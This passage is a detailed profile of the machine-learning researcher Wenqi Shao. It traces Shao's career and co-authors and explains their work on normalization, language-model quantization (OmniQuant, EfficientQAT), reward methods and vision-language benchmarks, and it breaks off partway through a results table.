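# Wenqi Shao: from doctoral research on normalization to multimodal models at Shanghai AI Laboratory

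## Who is Wenqi Shao, and with whom have they worked?

Wenqi Shao (邵文琪) is a researcher in machine learning and computer vision. They received a doctorate from the Chinese University of Hong Kong (CUHK) in 2022 and then became a research scientist at Shanghai AI Laboratory. Their early papers are mostly about normalization, a way of keeping the numbers inside a neural network in a stable range. Later papers are about shrinking large language models to use less memory, and about testing and training vision-language models, which take images and text and answer in text. In 2025, Shao and many others co-authored SafeWork-R1, a project on safety training.

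### Education and internships

Shao studied mathematics at the University of Electronic Science and Technology of China, in Chengdu, and graduated in 2017, ranked first of 40. Shao was then a doctoral student at CUHK's Multimedia Laboratory (MMLab) from 2018 to 2022, according to the lab's *People / Alumni* page. Xiaogang Wang, Ping Luo and Hongsheng Li supervised the doctorate. MMLab is a computer-vision group whose earlier doctoral students include Kaiming He, later known for residual networks. As a student, Shao was a teaching assistant in courses on embedded systems, linear algebra and probability, and in 2021 gave an invited talk at a Chinese workshop on normalization methods.

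Shao did at least three internships, at SenseTime Research, Huawei's Noah's Ark group and Tencent's ARC Lab. Their dates are not public, but Shao's papers with researchers from those companies give a rough idea. Shao's co-authors include Zhanghui Kuang of SenseTime on a January 2019 preprint about object detection, Zhenguo Li of Huawei on papers from 2021 and 2022, and Yixiao Ge of Tencent on two papers from December 2021 and July 2022. If those papers came out of the internships, Shao worked with industry through much of the doctorate and was at Tencent near the end of it.

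Shao passed the oral thesis defence in August 2022. Neither MMLab nor the main computer-science bibliographies list the thesis, so its title cannot be found there.

### Shanghai AI Laboratory

Shanghai AI Laboratory is a government-backed research institute that opened in 2020. It builds datasets and benchmarks, and it trains and releases its own models, including the InternVL family of vision-language models. Bowen Zhou has been its director and chief scientist since April 2024. According to Tsinghua University's *Bowen Zhou*, he was a senior executive at the e-commerce company JD.com from 2017 to 2021 and was founding dean of JD.com's AI research institute.

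According to CUHK's Multimedia Laboratory (MMLab), at least seven of its former members besides Shao have gone to Shanghai AI Laboratory, including Peng Gao, who has co-written many papers with Shao.

Shao probably joined the laboratory between August 2022, the month of the doctoral defence, and May 2023, by which time Shao was publishing with Kaipeng Zhang, a researcher there. This is uncertain, since co-authors don't always share an employer.

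Shao has described their interests as the evaluation and reasoning of multimodal foundation models (large general-purpose models that handle more than text), compression, and the joint design of models and hardware. In April 2025, *Wenqi Shao*, their profile on the model- and data-sharing site Hugging Face, listed only "LLM Compression, Multimodal Modeling". Neither description mentions safety. This is weak evidence about what Shao cares about, since researchers rarely keep such descriptions up to date, but it counts against treating Shao as primarily a safety researcher.

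### Affiliation in late 2026

In October 2025, Shao still gave their post as research scientist at Shanghai AI Laboratory. *RetroAgent* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a March paper on training AI agents, also lists Shao there. Later papers suggest that Shao may have moved. *Leveraging Error Diversity in Group Rollouts for Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026), dated 16 May, lists a Wenqi Shao at JD.com. The 2 November version of *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning* (Xie, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) also lists a Wenqi Shao at the company, in a research arm called JD Explore Academy.

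The Wenqi Shao on the two JD papers is very probably the same person. Xiaoying Zhang, who led RetroAgent from Shanghai AI Laboratory and shared the corresponding authorship with Shao, is listed next to Shao on both JD papers, also with a JD affiliation. Jiaqi Wang, the last author of both, describes a similar career in *Jiaqi Wang*: a doctorate at the Multimedia Laboratory, a post at Shanghai AI Laboratory, then a research directorship at JD Explore Academy.

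Two pieces of evidence are harder to reconcile with this account. *Design First, Code Later* (Cui, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a May paper on generating presentation slides, gives Shao an e-mail address at pjlab.org.cn, the domain that staff of Shanghai AI Laboratory use. Papers often carry the affiliation under which the work began, so the address may be out of date. By June 2026, Shao's Hugging Face profile, *SII*, carried the label of the Shanghai Innovation Institute, an institution for AI research and education. It also listed Shao as a member of two other groups, OpenGVLab, which publishes vision models from Shanghai AI Laboratory, and AI45Research, whose name matches the "AI-45° Law" in the title of SafeWork-R1. None of the three appeared there in April 2025. Wang is an adjunct doctoral supervisor at the Shanghai Innovation Institute, and Shao may have a similar arrangement, but the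 profile gives no job title.

Shao most likely moved to JD in the spring of 2026. Their position there is unknown, as is whether they still have a formal tie to Shanghai AI Laboratory.

### Ping Luo, Yu Qiao and Kaipeng Zhang

Three people recur in Shao's publications. Ping Luo, a computer-vision researcher at the University of Hong Kong, was one of Shao's doctoral supervisors and has remained a co-author. Yu Qiao is a generation older. MMLab lists him as a postdoctoral fellow in 2006 and 2007, and later as a professor and director at the Shenzhen Institutes of Advanced Technology. He then took a senior role at Shanghai AI Laboratory. Kaipeng Zhang is closer to a peer. His profile on AMiner, a site that aggregates researchers' records, lists first places in competitions on classifying smiles and gender (2016) and recognizing group emotions (2017).

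On 3 May 2025, the *Wenqi Shao* page in dblp, a large computer-science bibliography, listed 115 records. Many papers appear twice, once as a preprint and once in a journal or conference, and merging the duplicates leaves 81 works. Luo co-authored 63 of these, Zhang 40 and Qiao 38, including 26 that all three co-authored.

Luo worked with Shao both during the doctorate and afterwards, while Qiao and Zhang became co-authors during Shao's years at Shanghai AI Laboratory. Luo is on 12 of the 13 works that Shao had produced by the end of 2022, all except the detection paper with SenseTime. Qiao's first joint paper with Shao is about self-driving cars, and his name is on the version published in 2023 but not on the June 2022 preprint. Zhang's first joint paper with Shao dates from May 2023.

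These counts stop in May 2025 and miss a busy period. A later bibliography on the csauthors site, *Wenqi Shao*, lists at least 128 papers up to the end of 2025. That figure is not comparable with the 81 because it counts some works twice. For example, EfficientQAT, a compression method, appears as a 2024 preprint and again as a 2025 conference paper.

Bibliographies can also merge different people who share a name. There is no sign of this in dblp's list. Six of the 81 works have none of Luo, Qiao and Zhang among their authors, but each of the six has a co-author who wrote another paper with Shao. FOCAL, a 2026 paper on matching heart-signal recordings to clinical reports, is more doubtful. It is on the *Wenqi Shao* author page in the ACL Anthology, an archive of language-technology research, but none of its other five authors is in the earlier list. Shao has worked on medical images before,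 so the subject does not rule it out, but the paper should not count as theirs without a confirmed affiliation.

Wenqi Shao and Jing Shao are different people. Jing Shao works on the safety and robustness of multimodal models at Shanghai AI Laboratory, and also earned a doctorate at CUHK under Xiaogang Wang, in 2016, according to Jing Shao's *Amanda Shao*. A reference to "Shao" in the laboratory's safety work could mean either person.

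### What a place in the author list means

In machine learning papers, the first author has usually done most of the work, and the last is usually a senior researcher who supervised it. An author listed in between may have designed a key experiment, contributed data, or advised at a few meetings. Shao is 25th of 40 authors on the preprint for InternVL 2.5, one of the laboratory's vision-language models, and it's impossible to tell from that position alone what they did.

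Footnotes sometimes help show what each author did. "Equal contribution" means that the marked authors share the credit that normally goes to the first author. The corresponding author answers questions about the paper and often directed the project, but isn't always listed last. Xie and colleagues mark their first three authors as equal contributors and name Baobao Chang of Peking University, third from the end, as corresponding author. Shao is 15th of 18 and has no mark. In RetroAgent, Shao is last of five and one of two corresponding authors, which makes a directing role much more plausible. The meaning of the symbols varies between papers. An asterisk marks equal contribution in the paper by Xie and colleagues, but project leadership in the one by Zhang and colleagues.

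Read this way, the 81 works show Shao making the usual progression from doing experiments to supervising people who do them. Shao is first author of seven, five from the doctoral period and two from August 2023, including OmniQuant, a method for compressing language models. They are last author of three, all from April 2024 or later, including MM-Eureka, on training vision-language models to reason. Shao's personal contribution to the recent papers is therefore harder to determine. Luo is last author of about half of the 81 works and Zhang of eleven, so even within this circle Shao was often not the senior author.

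### The technical ideas behind the papers

A neural network is a long calculation arranged in layers. Each layer multiplies a list of input numbers by stored numbers called weights, adds up the results and passes them through a simple non-linear function. The resulting values, called activations, become the input of the next layer. Training adjusts the weights until the final output is useful. After that the weights stay fixed, while the activations change with every input. Normalization works on activations, while compression mostly works on weights because they take up most of the memory.

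A vision-language model typically joins an image encoder to a language model. The encoder cuts a picture into patches and turns each into a list of numbers. Another component converts these lists into a form that the language model can process alongside the words of a question, and the language model then writes the answer. Researchers compare such models using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with a scoring rule. A benchmark score depends on its questions and on how the scoring treats an answer in an unexpected format, so two benchmarks can rank the same models differently.

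Developers rarely train a new model from scratch for each purpose. They fine-tune an existing one, which means training it further on chosen examples, such as questions about charts paired with good answers. This kind of fine-tuning teaches the model to imitate the examples. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own answers, something scores them, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely.

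The scoring can be very simple. For a mathematics problem a program compares the final answer with the known one and gives 1 or 0. In Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a widely used method that Xie and colleagues take as their starting point, the model answers the same question several times, and each answer then receives an "advantage":

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mu}{\sigma + \epsilon}$$

Here $r_i$ is the score of answer $i$, $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the scores in the group, and $\epsilon$ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. Suppose four of ten answers are right. The mean is 0.4 and the standard deviation is about 0.49, so each right answer gets an advantage of roughly +1.22 and each wrong one gets −0.82. Training then makes the right answers more likely and the wrong ones less likely. If all ten answers are right, or all ten are wrong,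 every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that question.

Such a score is crude, and Shao has tried to refine it in their most recent papers with JD. Liu and colleagues observed that wrong answers are informative too. On one competition problem whose answer was 50, a model made 32 attempts; nine gave 9, six gave 0 and four gave 41, and each of these wrong answers came from a different misreading of the same calculation. Their method penalizes the most common wrong answers more and rare ones less, so that the model keeps exploring. Across seven mathematics benchmarks, Qwen3-8B, an open language model, averaged 54.1 with this method and 47.8 with the best existing method they tested. On the smaller Qwen3-4B, the gain was only 1.9 points.

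Xie and colleagues sampled 1,000 solutions and had each step judged separately. The usual method would have rewarded the 18.2% of steps that were wrong in solutions with a correct final answer, and penalized the 49.9% that were right in solutions with a wrong one. Their method uses a language model to check each step against a list of criteria written for that problem, then adjusts the reward for that step alone. The reward therefore depends partly on another model's judgement, which can be mistaken. On six mathematics benchmarks, Qwen3-8B scored 3.57 points higher with this method than with an earlier one that uses such a list to give the whole answer a single score.

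## What did Shao's work on normalization and model compression contribute?

Much of Shao's doctoral work was about normalization inside neural networks, which subtracts a group's mean and divides by its standard deviation, as the advantage formula in GRPO does. The work partly explained why batch normalization, a widely used version, helps networks handle new data. It also produced several new versions, most of which raised image-classification accuracy by 0.5 to 2 percentage points. Shao's later work on compressing language models seems to have lasted better. Researchers were still using two methods from that work, OmniQuant and EfficientQAT, as baselines in 2026, although newer methods now beat both when each weight is stored in only two bits.

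### Batch, layer and instance normalization

All the common versions use one formula:

$$\hat{x} = \gamma\,\frac{x-\mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+\epsilon}} + \beta$$

Here $x$ is one activation, $\mu$ and $\sigma^2$ are the mean and variance of some set of activations, and $\epsilon$ has the same role as in GRPO. The fraction gives the set a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The network learns $\gamma$ and $\beta$, which rescale and shift the result.

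The versions differ in which activations go into the set. A convolutional network, the usual kind of image network before transformers, turns each image into a stack of channels. Each channel is a grid of numbers recording how strongly one feature, such as an edge, appears at each position. Suppose a layer processes 32 images together, with 64 channels of 56 × 56 numbers per image:

| Method | What one mean covers | Values in each mean | Number of means |
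|---|---|---|---|
| Batch normalization | One channel, across all images | 100,352 | 64 |
| Instance normalization | One channel of one image | 3,136 | 2,048 |
| Layer normalization | All channels of one image | 200,704 | 32 |

Only batch normalization makes the result for one image depend on the other images in its batch. After training, the network replaces the batch's statistics with fixed averages, so the step becomes a linear operation that software can merge into the layer before it.

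### Why batch normalization regularizes a network

Regularization is anything in training that keeps a network from fitting the peculiarities of its training examples. *Towards Understanding Regularization in Batch Normalization* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2018) traces batch normalization's regularizing effect to its dependence on the other images in a batch. Shao is third author and one of three equal contributors.

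A network sees each training image many times, each time in a different random batch, so the mean and standard deviation applied to that image keep changing. With $M$ images in a batch, the batch mean varies around the true mean with variance $\sigma^2/M$. Luo and colleagues treated this variation as random noise and averaged the training loss over it:

$$\text{expected loss} \approx \text{loss with fixed statistics} + \zeta\gamma^2$$

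The first term is the loss the network would have without noise, using the mean and standard deviation of all the data. The second is a penalty on $\gamma$, called gamma decay, whose strength $\zeta$ is proportional to $1/M$. Noise in the batch mean penalizes neurons more when their outputs are large, which discourages the network from relying on a few of them. Noise in the standard deviation penalizes large gradients and correlations between neurons.

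If this is right, the regularization should weaken as batches grow. The team trained ResNet-18, a small standard image network, on the 50,000 small training images in CIFAR-10. Validation accuracy fell when they raised the batch size from 128 to 1,024. They then removed the noise by estimating the statistics from 10,000 training images, and added the penalty explicitly. This version beat ordinary batch normalization. The test is good because it separates the noise from its supposed effect, but the method takes too much computation for everyday use. The main derivation also covers only one layer and assumes its neurons are independent. Luo and colleagues extended it to deeper networks but still described the optimization and generalization of those networks as an open problem.

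Bjorck, Gomes and colleagues gave a different explanation in *Understanding Batch Normalization* (2018). Their experiments suggested that batch normalization mainly allows a larger learning rate, meaning bigger steps during training, and that the bigger steps cause faster training and better results on new data. Luo and colleagues also derived a higher maximum learning rate, but the two accounts differ on whether the noise matters in its own right.

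Two of Luo and colleagues' experiments suggest that noise in the batch statistics helps prevent overfitting. They raised the learning rate in proportion to the batch size, so smaller steps can't explain the drop in accuracy with large batches. They also took a network that had almost stopped changing under batch normalization, removed the batch statistics, and continued training with a small learning rate. Training loss fell while validation loss rose, as expected if the noise had been preventing overfitting. Neither experiment measures how much of the total benefit comes from noise, and both mechanisms probably contribute.

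### Sparse Switchable Normalization

No version of normalization is best for every task. In 2018 Ping Luo and others had proposed Switchable Normalization, which calculates batch, instance and layer statistics and lets each layer of the network learn how to mix them. The mixing weights come from the softmax function:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

where the $z_k$ are learned numbers. An exponential is never zero, so no weight ever reaches zero. Every layer must therefore go on calculating all three sets of statistics after training, even where one of them has nearly all the weight.

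*SSN* (Shao, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) introduced Sparse Switchable Normalization, which starts with a mixture and ends with a single choice. Shao is first author and shares equal credit with Tianjian Meng. The normalized activation is

$$\hat{h} = \gamma\,\frac{h-\sum_k p_k\mu_k}{\sqrt{\sum_k p'_k\sigma_k^2+\epsilon}}+\beta$$

with separate weights $p_k$ for the means and $p'_k$ for the variances. By the end of training, one weight in each set must be 1 and the others 0. A penalty on non-zero weights might achieve this, but developers would have to retune its strength for different networks and tasks. Shao and colleagues instead replaced softmax with a new function, SparsestMax.

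Three non-negative weights that add up to 1 can be drawn as a point in a triangle. Each corner represents one normalizer alone, and the centre represents an equal mixture of all three, (1/3, 1/3, 1/3). SparsestMax returns the point in the triangle nearest to $z$ that is at least a distance $r$ from the centre. During training, $r$ grows steadily from zero until only the corners are far enough away.

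Take $z = (0.5, 0.3, 0.2)$, for which softmax gives (0.39, 0.32, 0.29). If $z$ stays fixed while $r$ grows, SparsestMax gives:

- **r = 0.15:** (0.5, 0.3, 0.2). These numbers already add up to 1, and the point is about 0.22 from the centre, so nothing changes.
- **r = 0.3:** (0.56, 0.29, 0.15). The point is now too close to the centre, and the function pushes it straight outwards.
- **r = 0.6:** (0.81, 0.19, 0). A straight push would make the third weight negative, so the point moves to the edge of the triangle and then along it.
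- **r = 0.816:** (1, 0, 0). Only the corners are left, and the nearest one wins.

In real training $z$ also changes, but a weight that reaches zero receives no further gradient and stays there, which stops a layer from switching back and forth. The choice is usually settled when the circle of radius $r$ first touches the triangle's sides, at $r \approx 0.41$. By default this happens around epoch 41 of 100 (an epoch is one pass through the training data). Shao and colleagues tried moving it to different epochs between 40 and 70, and accuracy stayed within 0.04 points of 77.2%.

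Their main test used ResNet-50, a larger network with 53 normalization layers. They ran it on ImageNet, which has 1.28 million training images in 1,000 categories. For comparison, they included group normalization, which averages over groups of channels within one image.

| Method | Accuracy, 32 images per GPU | Accuracy, 2 images per GPU | Images per second after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Batch normalization | 76.4% | 65.3% | 260 |
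| Group normalization | 75.9% | 75.9% | 183 |
| Switchable Normalization | 76.9% | 75.6% | 184 |
| Sparse Switchable Normalization | 77.2% | 75.9% | 216 |

Instance and layer normalization alone reached 71.6% and 74.7% with 32 images per GPU. The sparse version was about 18% faster and slightly more accurate than the softmax mixture, but still slower than plain batch normalization. It beat batch normalization by a large margin only with very small batches, where group normalization did equally well.

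The gradual narrowing seems to help. When the team kept only the heaviest normalizer in each layer of a trained softmax mixture and trained for another 20 epochs, accuracy was 76.8%. Results on other tasks were mixed. On Cityscapes, a test of labelling every pixel in street scenes, the sparse version scored 75.7 and the softmax mixture 75.8. On Kinetics, a video dataset, the sparse version scored at least 0.3 points lower when each GPU processed four clips. The main contribution was therefore greater speed at roughly equal accuracy.

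### Channel Equilibrium and Dynamic Token Normalization

*Channel Equilibrium Networks for Learning Deep Representation* (Shao, Tang and colleagues, 2020) deals with channels whose values shrink almost to zero during training and contribute little to the output. Shao and colleagues added a step after normalization that reduces correlations between channels and makes their contributions more equal. This step raised ResNet-50's ImageNet accuracy from 76.6% to 78.3% with 0.5% more arithmetic, but it increased running time on an ordinary processor by about 28%.

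Vision transformers divide an image into patches and represent each patch as a list of numbers called a token. Layer normalization standardizes each token separately, so all tokens end up with a similar overall magnitude wherever they lie in the image. *Dynamic Token Normalization Improves Vision Transformers* (Shao, Ge and colleagues, 2021) argues that this removes differences between patches that the network needs to pick up local detail. Instance normalization preserves these differences by averaging across tokens, but a single average over the whole image may combine a tree at the top with snow at the bottom. Instance normalization reduced a small vision transformer's ImageNet accuracy from 79.9% to 77.7%.

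Dynamic Token Normalization combines the two. A transformer has several attention heads, parallel components that each combine information from different patches. For head $h$, the mean is

$$\mu^h = \lambda^h\mu^h_{\text{layer}} + (1-\lambda^h)P^h x^h$$

The first part is the mean within each token. The second is an average across tokens, weighted by $P^h$, which initially gives most weight to nearby patches. Training sets the balance $\lambda^h$ between the two parts, and the method mixes the variance in a similar way. A full table of weights between patches would add millions of learned numbers, so the method calculates $P^h$ from the patches' relative positions, using three learned numbers per head.

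Replacing layer normalization in this way raised ImageNet accuracy by 0.5 to 1.2 points across several vision transformers. The paper's main example is a small model with nine heads instead of the usual six, which improved from 80.6% to 81.7%. With six heads, the gain was 0.7 points. The nine-head model needed 5.4% more arithmetic, but Swin-T, another vision transformer, needed about 13% more. Averaging over nearby patches without any layer normalization gave 81.2% on the nine-head model, so both parts of the mixture help. It is unclear whether any current model uses the method.

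### OmniQuant

Large language models made memory a more pressing problem. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, needs 350 GB just to hold its weights at 16 bits each, which takes at least five GPUs with 80 GB of memory. Quantization stores weights with fewer bits. With $N$ bits there are $2^N$ possible values, so a 2-bit weight can take only four. The standard method turns a weight $W$ into a whole number and back again:

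$$W_{\text{int}} = \operatorname{clamp}\!\left(\operatorname{round}\!\left(\tfrac{W}{s}\right)+z,\;0,\;2^N-1\right), \qquad \hat{W} = (W_{\text{int}}-z)\,s$$

The step size $s$ is the gap between neighbouring values, $z$ sets which whole number stands for zero, and the clamp cuts off anything outside the range.

Post-training quantization rounds the numbers in a finished model, using a little sample text. Quantization-aware training continues to train the model with the rounding in place, which usually preserves more accuracy but takes far more computation. *OmniQuant* (Shao, Chen and colleagues, 2023), on which Shao and Mengzhao Chen are equal first authors, aimed for the accuracy of quantization-aware training with the computation of post-training quantization. It leaves the original weights unchanged and learns only a few settings that control the rounding.

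One set of learned settings in OmniQuant determines how far to clip the range of the weights at each end. Suppose that most weights in a group lie between −0.1 and 0.1 but one is 0.8. Spreading four values over the whole range puts them 0.3 apart, and all the small weights become 0. If the upper limit is 0.2 instead, the available values are −0.1, 0, 0.1 and 0.2. The outlier is then badly wrong, because it becomes 0.2, but the small weights keep some of their differences.

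The other settings deal with activations, where a few channels often have much larger values than the rest. OmniQuant shifts and rescales these channels and makes the opposite change to the weights and bias:

$$XW+B = \left[\frac{X-\delta}{s}\right]\left[sW\right] + \left[B+\delta W\right]$$

In this equation, $s$ is a scaling factor for each channel, different from the step size above. If one activation is 60 and its neighbours are near 1, dividing it by 10 and multiplying the matching weights by 10 leaves the output unchanged but makes the activations easier to round. Earlier methods set these factors by hand or by a simple search.

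OmniQuant works through the model one block (a small group of layers) at a time. It adjusts the settings for each block to bring the quantized block's output as close as possible to the original's. Shao and colleagues used 128 text segments and one 40 GB GPU. Quantizing Meta's Llama 2 models, released in 2023 with 7 to 70 billion weights, took 1 to 16 hours.

They measured the damage mostly by perplexity, which is higher when a model predicts text less well. The smallest Llama 2 model had a perplexity of 5.47 at full precision. With 4-bit weights, OmniQuant gave 5.74, compared with 5.83 for GPTQ and 6.15 for AWQ, two popular post-training methods. With a separate step size for each group of 128 weights, the three were nearly equal at 5.58, 5.61 and 5.62. At 2 bits without this grouping, GPTQ's perplexity was about 7,700 and OmniQuant's was 37.37, which was far better but still much worse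 than at full precision.

Quantizing the activations as well was harder. With weights and activations both at 4 bits, the 7-billion-weight model of the original LLaMA series averaged 52.65% on six reasoning and reading tests, compared with 48.43% for the best earlier method tested and 64.09% at full precision. Hardware at the time also had no ready-made support for this format. The practical benefit came from quantizing only the weights to 4 bits, which nearly doubled the same model's speed, from 69 to 134 tokens (pieces of words) per second.

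### EfficientQAT

*EfficientQAT* (Chen, Shao and colleagues, 2024) addressed the 2-bit problem by training much more of the model. Chen is the first author. Shao is the second author and one of two corresponding authors, which suggests that Shao had a supervising role.

The method has two phases. The first still trains one block at a time, but it trains all of the block's weights along with their step sizes and zero points. The second freezes the rounded weights and trains only the step sizes across the whole model, so that blocks can compensate for each other's errors. Each phase uses 4,096 text samples.

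Chen and colleagues tested how much training more parameters helped on the smallest Llama 2 model at 2 bits. They used five multiple-choice tests of common-sense reasoning, on which random guessing would score about 35%. Training only the clipping limits, as OmniQuant does for weights, gave 53.20%. Training everything within each block gave 58.99% and raised peak memory only from 6.4 to 8.5 GB. Adding the second phase raised the score to 60.14%, compared with 64.86% at full precision.

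The best-known result is a 2-bit version of the 70-billion-weight Llama 2 model, which took 41 hours to produce on a single 80 GB GPU. Storing a step size for every 64 weights raises the average to about 2.28 bits per weight, so the weights shrink from roughly 140 GB to 20 GB.

| Version of the 70-billion-weight Llama 2 model | Average accuracy on the five tests | GPU hours to produce |
|---|---|---|
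| Full precision | 72.41% | – |
| OmniQuant, 2 bits | 54.87% | up to 16 |
| EfficientQAT, 2 bits | 69.48% | 41 |
| AQLM, 2 bits | 69.85% | 336 |
| QuIP#, 2 bits | 70.91% | 300 |

AQLM and QuIP# were more accurate. Both use vector quantization, which replaces several weights at a time with an entry from a list of stored patterns. Chen and colleagues argued that evenly spaced values suit existing hardware and software better, and their method also needed at most a seventh of the computing resources to run.

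The loss is larger than 2.93 points for newer models. The 70-billion-weight Llama 3 model, from 2024, lost 7.44 points, falling from 75.33% to 67.89%. Chen and colleagues thought Llama 3 models were harder to quantize, and acknowledged that a gap remained at 2 bits.

### Use of these methods in 2026

Researchers now use OmniQuant mainly as a baseline and a starting point for experiments. *ThinQuant* (September 2026) lists it among earlier post-training methods and builds on a different approach, which rotates a model's internal values to make them easier to round. *The Devil Is in the Reconstruction Loss Scale* (October 2026) reported that changing how OmniQuant measures each block's error cut perplexity from 36.92 to 16.06 for the smallest Llama 2 model at 2 bits. This suggests that part of OmniQuant's weakness at 2 bits came from its training objective, though even with the change, average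 accuracy was only 49.97%, compared with 70.45% at full precision.

In practical use at 4 bits, compatibility can matter more than small differences in accuracy. *Budget-Aware Compression Pipeline for Single-GPU LLM Inference* (2026) chose AWQ partly because it works easily with mainstream software for running models. In 2023, OmniQuant's perplexity on the smallest Llama 2 model was only 0.04 points better than AWQ's when both used groups of 128 weights, which is probably too little to make developers switch.

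EfficientQAT was still a reasonable choice for researchers in mid-2026. In July, *Reliability Scaling Laws for Quantized Large Language Models* (2026) used it as the only example of quantization-aware training and found that it clearly improved on post-training methods at 2 bits. In August, *A Target-Centric Survey of Quantization-Aware Training* (2026) also tabulated EfficientQAT's results.

EfficientQAT is no longer the most accurate 2-bit method. In April, *Bit-by-Bit* (2026) reported a perplexity of 11.02 on a 3-billion-weight Llama 3.2 model, against 13.31 for EfficientQAT. Much of the recent progress uses vector quantization, which Chen and colleagues avoided. *LC-QAT* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) made vector quantization easier to train and reported beating leading quantization-aware methods with 0.1% to 10% of the training data. By October, *E8-QAT* (2026) used LC-QAT and another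 vector method, PV-Tuning, as its quantization-aware baselines, and did not include EfficientQAT.

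## How have Shao and their colleagues tested and trained vision-language models?

Since 2023, Shao and their colleagues at Shanghai AI Laboratory have built several benchmarks for vision-language models. On two of these, MMT-Bench and MMIU, the models of 2024 were fairly good at recognizing and describing what was in a picture, but much worse at locating things precisely or working out how several pictures were related in space. Another project, Vision-Language Bootstrapping, rewrites existing test items, partly because many overlap with training data. In 2025 some of the same people used reinforcement learning to train MM-Eureka, a model for mathematics problems with images. Its scores improved, but later research casts doubt on the claim that it had learned to re-examine images.

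### LVLM-eHub

By mid-2023, few studies had broadly compared the many vision-language models available. In *LVLM-eHub*, Xu, Shao and colleagues (2023) compared eight, each with fewer than 10 billion weights. Shao is listed second and is one of four equal first authors, who include Kaipeng Zhang.

The team gathered 47 existing benchmarks and grouped them by the six abilities they test. Perception meant naming and counting objects, and knowledge acquisition meant reading text in images and writing captions. Reasoning and commonsense covered questions that need more than recognition. The last two were avoiding object hallucination, in which a model reports things that aren't in the picture, and planning for robots and game characters, where people judged the plans. No model had extra training for the individual tests. On ImageNet, the eight models named the right category 19% to 27% of the time,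 compared with 91% for the best specialized classifier.

Fixed questions can't cover everything people ask, so the team added an online arena. Users put a question to two anonymous models and voted for the better answer, and the team used the votes to calculate Elo ratings, the system used in chess. The two methods gave different results for InstructBLIP, which its developers had fine-tuned on 13 question-answering datasets. It had the highest average score for perception, and on one test of reading words it scored 83.9%, compared with 31.6% for LLaVA, another open model. But it placed sixth of eight in an arena ranking from June 2023. Xu and colleagues concluded that it had overfitted, meaning that it did well on questions like those in its training data but generalized poorly.

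That is plausible, but the arena is weak evidence for it. InstructBLIP was rated 1,003.7 and the leader 1,027.0. On the usual Elo scale, the leader would win about 53% of contests between the two. The order also changed within the month as more votes came in.

Models with a moderate amount of instruction training tended instead to invent objects. This also distorted caption scores, since the usual metric compares a model's wording with reference captions. The team found that breaking a question into smaller ones helped. ChatGPT wrote the smaller questions, the vision-language model answered them, and another language model checked whether the answers were good enough. The drawback is that the final score then depends partly on ChatGPT's reasoning.

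### MMT-Bench and MMIU

Ying, Meng and colleagues (2024), in *MMT-Bench*, argued that LVLM-eHub and similar benchmarks covered too few tasks and tested only basic skills. Some were also becoming too easy; one model had already scored 79.6 out of 100 on the popular MMBench. Shao is the last author of MMT-Bench and shares corresponding authorship with Zhang.

MMT-Bench has 31,325 multiple-choice questions on 162 subtasks, from driving to using a phone's interface, with 13 types of image, including medical scans, paintings and depth maps. The team listed the tasks, then searched for public datasets that fitted them and took at most 200 questions for each. They used fixed rules or ChatGPT to turn the data into questions and add wrong options. Scoring is simpler than in LVLM-eHub because the questions are multiple choice. Software looks in the model's answer for the chosen letter or the text of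 an option, and uses ChatGPT only if it finds neither.

In April 2024, InternVL-Chat, from Shao's own laboratory, scored highest of 30 models, at 63.4%. OpenAI's GPT-4V scored 62.0% and Google's Gemini Pro Vision 61.6%. Recognition was much easier than the other tasks and raised the overall scores. Gemini scored 84.7% on recognition, and its overall score fell to 55.1% without it.

BLIP2, an older model without instruction training, had come last in the LVLM-eHub arena ranking. On MMT-Bench it beat the LLaVA models, which had a lot of instruction training. Ying and colleagues suggested that this training makes free-form answers more appealing to people but doesn't help a model pick the right option. They also suggested that training on some tasks may hurt performance on others.

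Most benchmarks at the time used one image per question. *MMIU* (Meng, Wang and colleagues, 2024) tests models on several images at once, with 11,698 questions and 77,659 images. Questions have 6.64 images on average and at most 32. The 52 tasks include putting pictures in order and working out how a camera moved between two views. Some questions are unanswerable, for example because the team replaced the image that contained the answer. Shao is again last author and a corresponding author with Zhang.

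OpenAI's GPT-4o scored highest of the 24 models tested in August 2024, with 55.7%, and the best open model, InternVL2, was 5.4 points behind. Models were better at understanding what a set of images showed than at judging positions or the order of events. For models that accept only one image, the team combined the pictures into one, and some of these models beat others that had been fine-tuned on multi-image data. Multi-image understanding therefore seems to depend on skill with single images. Tasks with ordering, retrieval or very many images remained hard even after the team fine-tuned a model on them, so unfamiliarity can't explain all the failures.

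All these scores are now historical, since newer models have replaced every leading model in both tests.

### Data contamination and Vision-Language Bootstrapping

MMT-Bench and MMIU both reuse public data, so a model may have seen some of it during training. Such data contamination means a high score may partly reflect memory. In *Dynamic Multimodal Evaluation with Flexible Complexity by Vision-Language Bootstrapping*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) measured contamination for three other benchmarks and three widely used training sets. Shao is the paper's last author and one of its three corresponding authors.

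The team used an automatic similarity score to match test images with training images, and counted test images that scored above 0.9 as contaminated. They then used GPT-4 to check whether the caption of the matching training image was enough to answer the test question. In the worst cases, 84.46% of a benchmark's images had a match and 33.13% of its items could be answered from the caption. The overlap is large enough to be a concern, although a close match doesn't prove that any particular model memorized the item.

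Vision-Language Bootstrapping makes new test items from existing ones. It can add an object to the image, remove one, or extend the background. It can also rephrase the question, replace words in it, or add helpful or irrelevant text.

Suppose a photo shows two mugs on a table, and the question is how many mugs there are. To make the item harder, GPT-4V proposes an extra object that should leave the answer unchanged, such as a cat on a chair, and a place for it. The image editor PowerPaint then adds the object to the photo. GPT-4V also writes a true but irrelevant sentence to accompany the question, such as one about the curtains. The judge, InternVL-2, then checks whether "two" is still correct. If the cat covers one of the mugs, the judge should reject the item and the process starts again. After five failures, the original item stays in the test.

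The table shows accuracy on the full MMBench development set and scores on MM-Vet, which has free-form answers. The hard version adds an object and irrelevant text, as in the example. The easy version removes an object and adds a helpful description.

| Model | MMBench: hard | Original | Easy | MM-Vet: hard | Original | Easy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 79.55 | 85.27 | 86.32 | 43.66 | 73.94 | 77.15 |
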